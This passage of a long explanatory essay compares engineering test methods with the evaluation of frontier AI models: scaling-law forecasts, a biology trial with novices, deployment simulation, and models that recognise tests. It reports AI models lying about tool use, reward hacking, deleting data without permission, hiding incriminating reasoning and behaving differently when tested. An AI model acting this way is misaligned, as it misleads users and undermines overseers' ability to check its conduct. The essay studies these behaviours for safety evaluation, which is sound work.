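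Now suppose that ageing lowers the prediction to 9 and a replacement part raises the uncertainty to 2. The ratio falls to 1, so the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty. Engineers can act before the problem causes a failure, either by improving the experiments to reduce *U* or by increasing *M*, for instance by renewing the weapon's tritium gas more often.

The ratio is only as good as the estimate of *U*, which covers only the errors that analysts have thought of. Castle Bravo's designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out an important nuclear reaction. After a thousand later tests, the codes are unlikely to be missing another reaction that important. The tests are less useful for finding errors about how materials age, because no weapon exploded before 1992 contained 50-year-old plutonium. The laboratories have to study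 those slow changes in samples.

### The dispute over testing again

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. He didn't make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions and would check the other parts of the weapons.

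People who favour resuming explosive tests argue that small changes have accumulated for more than 30 years, and that most of the scientists who compared their predictions with real explosions have retired. The first argument is the same as EASA's concern about successive minor changes to an aircraft. Opponents reply that the United States has more test data than any other country, so a general return to testing would help its rivals more. They also point out that the laboratories have found and corrected problems without explosions.

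A single explosion would add little to the statistics, because the 3/*n* rule gives no useful limit on the failure rate after one success. The explosion would mainly be useful for checking the codes, provided that scientists fixed a detailed prediction beforehand and measured more than the total yield. A result far from the prediction would cast doubt on every weapon that depends on the same calculation.

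The American programme therefore relies on physical tests as well as simulation. It uses simulation to connect a large archive of full-scale tests to a steady supply of smaller experiments, for designs that have changed slowly. A country with the same computers but no archive could not make the same claim, and neither could the American laboratories for a radically new weapon. Even for existing designs, nobody has checked a complete weapon's calculated performance against an explosion since 1992, so the yearly reports could contain an error that neither the archive nor the smaller experiments would reveal.

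## Finding the equivalents for a frontier AI model

Developers of frontier AI models have no archive of full-scale tests like that of the American weapons laboratories. They have a few years of records from models that often differed a lot from one another, so they have to gather much of their evidence again for each new model. Most of the engineers' methods have some counterpart:

| Engineering step | Nearest AI counterpart | How close the match is |
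|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Artificial test environments | Partial: the model is real, but its users and surroundings are imitations |
| Scale model | Smaller model of the same family | Good for overall training progress, poor for many specific behaviours |
| Component test | Benchmark of a single capability | Loose: a capability isn't a separate part |
| Full-size test | Trial on real tasks with real people | Good, but slow and limited by the risk of harm |
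| Early supervised use | Limited release | Good, as long as the developer can still withdraw the model |

Engineers can test a wing spar to failure on its own and expect an identical spar to behave much the same way inside a wing. A language model uses the same network to answer biology questions, write code and talk to a worried customer. A score on one of these tasks doesn't show how the model will combine them.

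The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes AI companies' versions of component and full-size tests. The Forum is the companies' industry association. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check whether the model has one skill that experts think would remove an obstacle to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe version of a whole sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how many in each group succeed.

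*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute wrote before February 2025, describes a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing. The first tier is automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, testers spend one or two weeks probing the model by hand. If those results are worrying too, they may spend several weeks on expert attacks and trials with people.

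This differs from staged testing in aviation, where a wing that passes every small test still has to pass the big one. In the institute's scheme, a model that does well in the automated tests may never reach the harder ones, so nobody would catch a mistake in the first tier. The institute recognises this and calls it an open question how well the automated tests predict results in the harder ones. It also thought the science was not developed enough for independent testers to certify a model as safe.

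### Copying and rerunning the model

AI developers have one large advantage over aircraft makers. They can make thousands of identical copies of a finished model, run them all at once and record every input and output. Copies don't vary in strength as wings do, and testing doesn't destroy them. If a copy does something dangerous, the developer can restart another from the same point, change one detail and see whether that copy does the same thing.

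The same question can still produce different answers, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this randomness to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability *p* that each question would produce a harmful answer, mostly from the model's own word probabilities. A question with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer will almost certainly look safe to anyone who asks it once, but it is 1,000 times as likely to produce one as a question with a one in 10 million chance.

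They then looked at how the highest *p* in a set of questions grows with the number of questions, *n*. It roughly follows

−log *p* = *c*/*n*^*k*

where *c* and *k* are fitted to the test results. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a *p* of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a *p* of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* has fallen from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in *n*. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should then have a *p* of about one in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

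When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A tenfold error would be very large for a wing. But counting 900 harmless answers would show only that the average failure rate is probably below one in 300, and would not show how risky the worst question is.

### Where the comparison breaks down

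The forecast assumes that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI has tried to make them more alike by running real past conversations through unreleased models. But old conversations can't include uses that nobody has thought of yet.

The model's abilities can also change after release. The AI Security Institute's examples include connecting a model to web search, training it further for a special purpose, and building software around it that lets it work through long tasks. Outsiders can do some of this without asking the developer. An airline can't fit a new wing without someone checking the result, and the FAA has classes for deciding how much new evidence a modified structure needs. AI developers have no comparable settled rule for when a model with new tools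 counts as a new system.

Small changes to a test can also change the result. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a model may behave differently if it has a memory, tools or a role to play, or has reason to believe it is being tested. The Frontier Model Forum recommends asking for the same information in several ways, because a result may depend on the wording. Unlike a wing, a model may pass a severe test but fail a milder one. For example, it may refuse a blunt request for dangerous instructions but answer a politer one.

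Perhaps the most important difference is that AI researchers have no established theory equivalent to the equations of physics. Naval architects can use theory to convert a model ship's results to full size, but AI researchers have to fit curves to the results of earlier AI models and assume that the next one will follow the same trend.

### Using small models to predict large ones

The curves work best for training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the formula

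*L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. OpenAI fitted *a*, *b* and *c* to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computing. It made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to it.

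A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems. It recorded these predictions before training ended, much as analysts record their predictions for a wing before testing it. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

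The method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict a skill that all of them lack. Trends can also reverse. On one reasoning test, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

Researchers still disagree about how common such surprises are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. In the others, performance fell, jumped, went up and down or showed no clear trend. Two research groups could get different trends on the same task if they set up the test differently.

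Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) at Apple and found that accuracy *Q* on 12 popular benchmarks roughly followed

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

If accuracy rises from 1% to 10% when compute increases tenfold, −log *Q* has halved. The formula then predicts 32% accuracy after another tenfold increase and 56% after one more. For the larger models, the predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

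These two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models consistently, excluded results close to random guessing, and predicted results for models with at most 6.7 times as much computing. This short extrapolation doesn't show that a developer could predict results for a model 100 times larger, or one trained by a new method.

Better statistics can reduce the average prediction error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the progress of earlier models, and reports an average error of 2.0 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But a safety decision may depend on one dangerous skill that appears suddenly, and failing to predict that skill would hardly affect an average over 66 tasks.

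Developers can sometimes predict that larger models will have a skill by giving small models extra training on it, which makes the skill appear at a smaller size. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, Snell and colleagues used this method to predict whether a skill would emerge in models with up to four times as much computing power.

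A new training method can still put the next model outside the validation domain. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested ways to estimate a new model's abilities from those of older models, and found that the errors varied a lot between periods. One method underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had trained to work through problems at length before answering.

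### Unwanted behaviour in small and large models

Small models are less reliable guides to unwanted behaviour. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random starting points for each. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and the other seven, none larger than 120 billion parameters, never did.

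A developer who used a small member of the family as a scale model would probably have missed the problem. Among the models that failed once were two with 30 and 70 billion parameters, so repeated runs at those sizes might have given a warning. The evidence comes from one kind of training and few very large models, so it doesn't establish 200 billion parameters as a fixed threshold.

The effect of a remedy can also change with model size. Consistency training rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), it reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 58% of runs on smaller models. On models with 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in none of ten runs and on average made it worse. But it reduced emergent misalignment more reliably in the large models than in the small ones, so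 developers can't assume that a remedy always works less well on larger models.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found that the ability to recognise a test weakened as models got larger in one of the families it studied. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) had reported that this ability follows a regular trend with size.

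*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect underestimates of the effort needed to make a large model safe, even when the trend used fits small models well. Suppose that effort is the sum of two parts, 100*N*^0.5 and *N*^1.2, where *N* is the model's size in some unit. Between *N* = 1 and *N* = 10 the first part dominates, and the total rises from 101 to 332. Extending that trend to *N* = 10,000 gives about 11,800, but the true figure is about 73,100 because the second part now dominates. The paper is a single-author preprint and makes no claim about current frontier models, and the effort needed for real safety problems may not be a simple sum like this.

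Small models have nevertheless been useful for developing remedies. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems working as researchers had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, and that the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In the same month OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied behaviour and safeguards in smaller ones, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Starting with small runs is sensible because faults found in them are cheaper and safer to investigate. But the developer still has to test the large model, even if the small runs reveal no faults.

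### Written tests and a real laboratory

Benchmarks can also mislead when developers use them to predict what people will do with a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that one frontier model scored 43.8% on written questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while human experts scored 22.1%. The review also cites a 4.16-fold improvement among novices who used AI for biology tasks on a computer, but warns that both results may fail to predict success in a laboratory.

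*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, and the researchers randomly chose 77 who could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, so the filters could not have hidden an effect.

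The core task had three parts: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had made them. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three parts (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without it. At 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was, but the trial doesn't show that they were wrong about the effect of AI. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people finished.

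Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five laboratory tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

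The written tests may have been misleading because experts write the questions. A novice often doesn't know what to ask, or can't tell that an answer is wrong. The models frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, but those who used the models more did no better in cell culture.

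The trial had other limits. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. They had four hours of training in using AI and no software connecting the models to laboratory equipment. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Newer models and more practised users could produce a different result, so the trial can't show that a frontier model of late 2026 gives novices no dangerous help.

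Repeating the trial for every new model would be slow and expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need at least 250 people in each group. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months while models change from week to week. It proposes predicting the effect on people from benchmark scores:

*U* = β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + β*ₙBₙ*

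*U* is the improvement that a model gives its users, each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight on that score. Like the control variates method, this approach uses a few expensive tests to estimate how much weight to give the cheap ones. To estimate and check the β values, researchers would need more trials than the formula has benchmarks, and each trial would have to measure *U* far more precisely than this one did.

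## Simulating a model's deployment before release

Researchers can't repeat a long trial with people for every new model, but a developer with an older model in service already has records of what people ask it. OpenAI uses such records for deployment simulation, which runs an unreleased model on real past conversations to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these forecasts with the models' behavior after release. The researchers work at OpenAI, so the company was checking its own method on its own models.

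### The five steps

The researchers pick conversations with the current model at random and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for help with a tax form, then asked a follow-up question. The simulation keeps everything through the follow-up question, and GPT-5.4 answers it. The user never sees this answer, so it can't harm them, but the researchers also don't learn how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating more than one turn did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

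Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Fourth, the researchers add any important ones to their list, fix the grading instructions, and measure how often each kind occurs, using those rates as the forecast. Fifth, if OpenAI releases the model, they grade its real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the forecast.

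Developers often choose difficult prompts to test models. These prompts can reveal serious weaknesses, but they don't show how often those weaknesses will matter in ordinary use, which a random sample of real conversations can show.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations that people had with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and the rest were split equally among GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to only part of the models' use.

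The GPT-5.4 study tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included falsely claiming to have finished work and inventing search results. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded all the replies.

### How close the forecasts came

These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
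|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the models studied. For a real rate of 10, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Of the 20 forecasts, 15 were within a factor of two of the real rate and 19 were within a factor of four. The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase.

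All five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety decision. LOFT's computer code also made large errors, but it predicted higher fuel temperatures than the reactor reached.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, which come from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. They looked at the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

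The five-case gap comes from only two categories: extremist content, with three cases, and help with violent crime, with two. No model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts about extremist content, so those prompts predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. A test that always returns zero can't predict an increase, so the simulation has a real advantage here, but 13 cases are too few to measure it precisely. Nine of the 13 also involve earlier models, and the researchers made those forecasts after the models' release. When they included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

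### The forecast of no change

A forecaster could also skip the simulation and assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. To compare the two forecasts, the researchers scored each one by how probable it made the actual result. If a behaviour occurs in *K* of *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so it failed the main test the researchers had set.

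The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. Its predictions were closer to the real rate than a prediction of "no change" in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate had moved by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because "no change" is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

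The average score also depends heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead of "no change", while leaving out lying about tools would have put it much further behind. Extremist content is so rare that it hardly affects the average, although it may matter more to the person deciding on the release.

The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

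The researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the simulation with. They corrected both, although each correction made their method look worse. In the corrected analysis, the simulation beat the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmed, because they found and corrected the mistakes after seeing the outcomes. With the March forecasts, the *p*-value was 0.13.

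### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The user may then believe that the answer comes from a source. OpenAI classes this behavior, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, as a form of reward hacking.

The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been closer, with an error of about three times. The simulation predicted a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2, but the rate roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

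Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit step. The audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found this behaviour, which was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in these models' ChatGPT conversations. This is encouraging, but they already knew about it, and it was fairly common.

They also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations for anything missing from their list and found nothing new. In a sample of 700,000, a behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies should appear about 20 times, and almost certainly at least ten. The researchers assumed that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, but one successful detection is weak evidence for that.

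### Artificial surroundings and changed users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation runs the model differently from the real service, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. After release, the researchers could separate these errors by having GPT-5.4 answer again the conversations people had actually had with it. If *F* is the forecast, *M* the rate in this second simulation and *R* the real rate, then

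*F*/*R* = (*F*/*M*) × (*M*/*R*)

*F*, *M* and *R* all use the same model. Any difference between *F* and *M* comes from the conversations, because both use the same artificial surroundings. *M* and *R* use the same conversations, so any difference between them comes from the surroundings.

Imperfect surroundings caused most of the largest errors. With perfect surroundings, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the surroundings must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the public service, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking depends on a browser tool, so it could easily be sensitive to such a difference.

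This is fairly encouraging, because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the four models were closely related, so users had little reason to change how they used them. Users may ask a model with new capabilities for things nobody requested before, and those requests would fall outside the simulation's validation domain.

A developer can't calculate *M* for a new model before releasing it, but it can run the old model on that model's past conversations and compare the results with the record. In the GPT-5.6 system card, which describes that model's safety tests, OpenAI reports doing this with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

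OpenAI now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any constant error cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to its actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But the same correction would have made the forecast for non-violent crime worse, changing it from 12.0 to about 8.0 when the real rate was 11.4.

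### Simulating the tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model works as an agent, such as by editing files and running programs. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result may depend on files or websites that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would give it realistic results, but the model could then delete data or leak secrets, which are the harms the simulation is meant to forecast.

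Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' outputs. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.4 simulating the tools that GPT-5.5 called. They gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. When GPT-5.5 issued a command that needed only the code, GPT-5.4 could run it on the copy and return the real result.

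GPT-5.4 judged the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated session. Without the added context, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all of the context, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge's failure to tell simulated sessions from real ones depends on the judge as well as the simulation, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge over eight rounds. When GPT-5.6 Sol later judged simulations of its own sessions, it mistook them for real ones 42% of the time. A more direct check is to compare the rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions. For GPT-5.4's coding sessions, these rates agreed roughly within their margins of error.

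The original session is less useful when the new model acts differently. If the new model tries a command that isn't in the original session, the tool-simulating model may have to guess the result. Ariane 5's testers had a similar problem with their simulated guidance unit.

### Whether the model could tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in use, so the researchers checked how test-like the simulated conversations looked. They showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 a complete conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of ordinary tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and about 5.1% of simulated ones. Tests were often recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations they mislabelled mostly involved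 homework or people trying out the model.

GPT-5.2 explicitly wrote in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of the alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The rates in the simulated deployment were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

The contrast is less sharp for the tests that OpenAI uses to decide on releases, because many of those also come from real conversations. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 continue its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast the new model continues a conversation that an older model began. They did not test whether a model can detect that a different model wrote the earlier turns.

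One reply in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that models often start to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. This happens in real use too, so a simulation without such surprises could leave a model less suspicious than it will be after release.

### Using public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. With a sample of 100,000 of these conversations, the simulation's estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted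 which would behave better, when guessing would give 50%.

That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat conversations even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. But the errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to tool use as in the others. WildChat's conversations are mostly short, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

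Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

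No independent group appears to have replicated the main study by early October 2026. Outsiders can use WildChat to make a forecast, but they need the developer's private data to check it. The nearest outside parallel is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), in which the digital bank Nubank describes simulating its customer-service agents before customers use them. Nubank reports that it could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and that it caught faults in how the agents called tools. It used artificial replies for any tool that could change an account, so it did not test the systems behind those tools. It also relied on live results to decide what to deploy.

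### Rare failures, new abilities and the graders

Deployment simulation provides little evidence about rare catastrophes. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. By the 3/*n* rule, developers would need 30 million failure-free conversations to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but this works only if the old conversations can trigger the failure.

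Even a large sample can miss failures that arise from a model's new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI has kept using the simulation but has not always been able to carry out the fifth step. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the forecasts experimental and warned that some had significant biases. OpenAI then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real behaviour. Developers could avoid this by keeping the old version of the simulation, as EASA's draft policy suggests for aircraft models.

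One later forecast received some support. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase similar in size to the predicted one. But some of the sessions in the simulation came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than predicting the change from GPT-5.5's sessions alone.

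The method also depends on how well the graders detect misbehaviour. The same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses half of the misbehaviour in each, the forecast can still match the measured rate perfectly. Graders often detect deception by reading the model's written reasoning, which may become less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

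In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reasoning that is harder to read could explain some of that drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it, because Astra also did better in tests that measured actions. In one set of very hard hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on a forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But those exercises were artificial, and Astra may have recognised them as tests.

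## Testing a model that can recognise a test

Astra's clean record in those hacking exercises is hard to interpret because a language model can respond to the fact that someone is testing it. Its answer can depend on what it infers about who wrote the test and why. A wing bends according to the load, so if the rig applies the right forces, it makes no difference whether the wing is in a hangar or over the Atlantic. Tests of physical systems mislead only when the physical conditions are wrong, as they were in the arc jet tests of Orion's heat shield.

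The nearest precedent in engineering is probably the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the company admitted that this software detected laboratory emissions tests, from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. People at Volkswagen had written the rule deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. But a language model can learn from its training what tests look like, without anyone writing such a rule. It may also mistake real use for a test, so comparing its behaviour in tests and in real use is less conclusive.

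### Two kinds of suspicion

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. It has simulation awareness when it reasons that its surroundings, or the people in them, are not real. A model can have one without the other. In a hacking exercise, for example, it may correctly conclude that the computers are imitations without suspecting that anyone is checking whether it obeys the rules.

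Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, explain that a safety test can underestimate the danger if the model suspects its conduct is being checked and behaves better than it would in use. The test can also overestimate the danger, because a model may behave worse if it thinks its victims are fictional characters.

If a model misbehaves at rate *r* when it suspects nothing and at rate *s* when it does, and it is suspicious in a fraction *a* of the runs, the test measures

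*m* = (1 − *a*)*r* + *as*

A model with *r* = 10% might be suspicious in 40% of runs. If it suspects its conduct is being checked and *s* falls to 2%, the measured rate *m* is 6.8%. If it suspects it is in a simulation and *s* rises to 30%, *m* is 18%. Testers see only *m* unless they can tell in which runs the model was suspicious.

Tests of ability have a similar problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may deliberately do badly, or exploit its knowledge that the task is a test.

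Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly. In another, such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

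### Measuring what a model recognises

The easiest method is to read a model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. The AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. When the models could reason before answering, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%.

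Even this count depends on how repeated attempts are treated. Another AI model ran each scenario and could go back and try a different approach if the tested model became suspicious, so a scenario could raise suspicion on the first attempt but not the second. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average over attempts.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. This doesn't show that the models used the difference when they answered.

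Another method is to ask the model directly. Souly and colleagues showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test, or let a model finish a task and then asked whether the task had been a test. This measures whether models can recognise a test. It is probably closer to an upper bound on how often they do so unprompted, because a model may spot a test when asked but never consider the possibility while working.

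They also separated suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool that returns implausible results, from suspicion caused by the task itself. To test the effect of the environment alone, they took ordinary coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude and reran them in the test environment. The best model picked out the rerun version 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But all the models found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work.

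If a task makes a model suspect that it is being tested, the suspicion may be harmless as long as the same task would arouse it in real use. But testers most want to know how the model behaves in rare, high-stakes situations, which look staged partly because they are rare.

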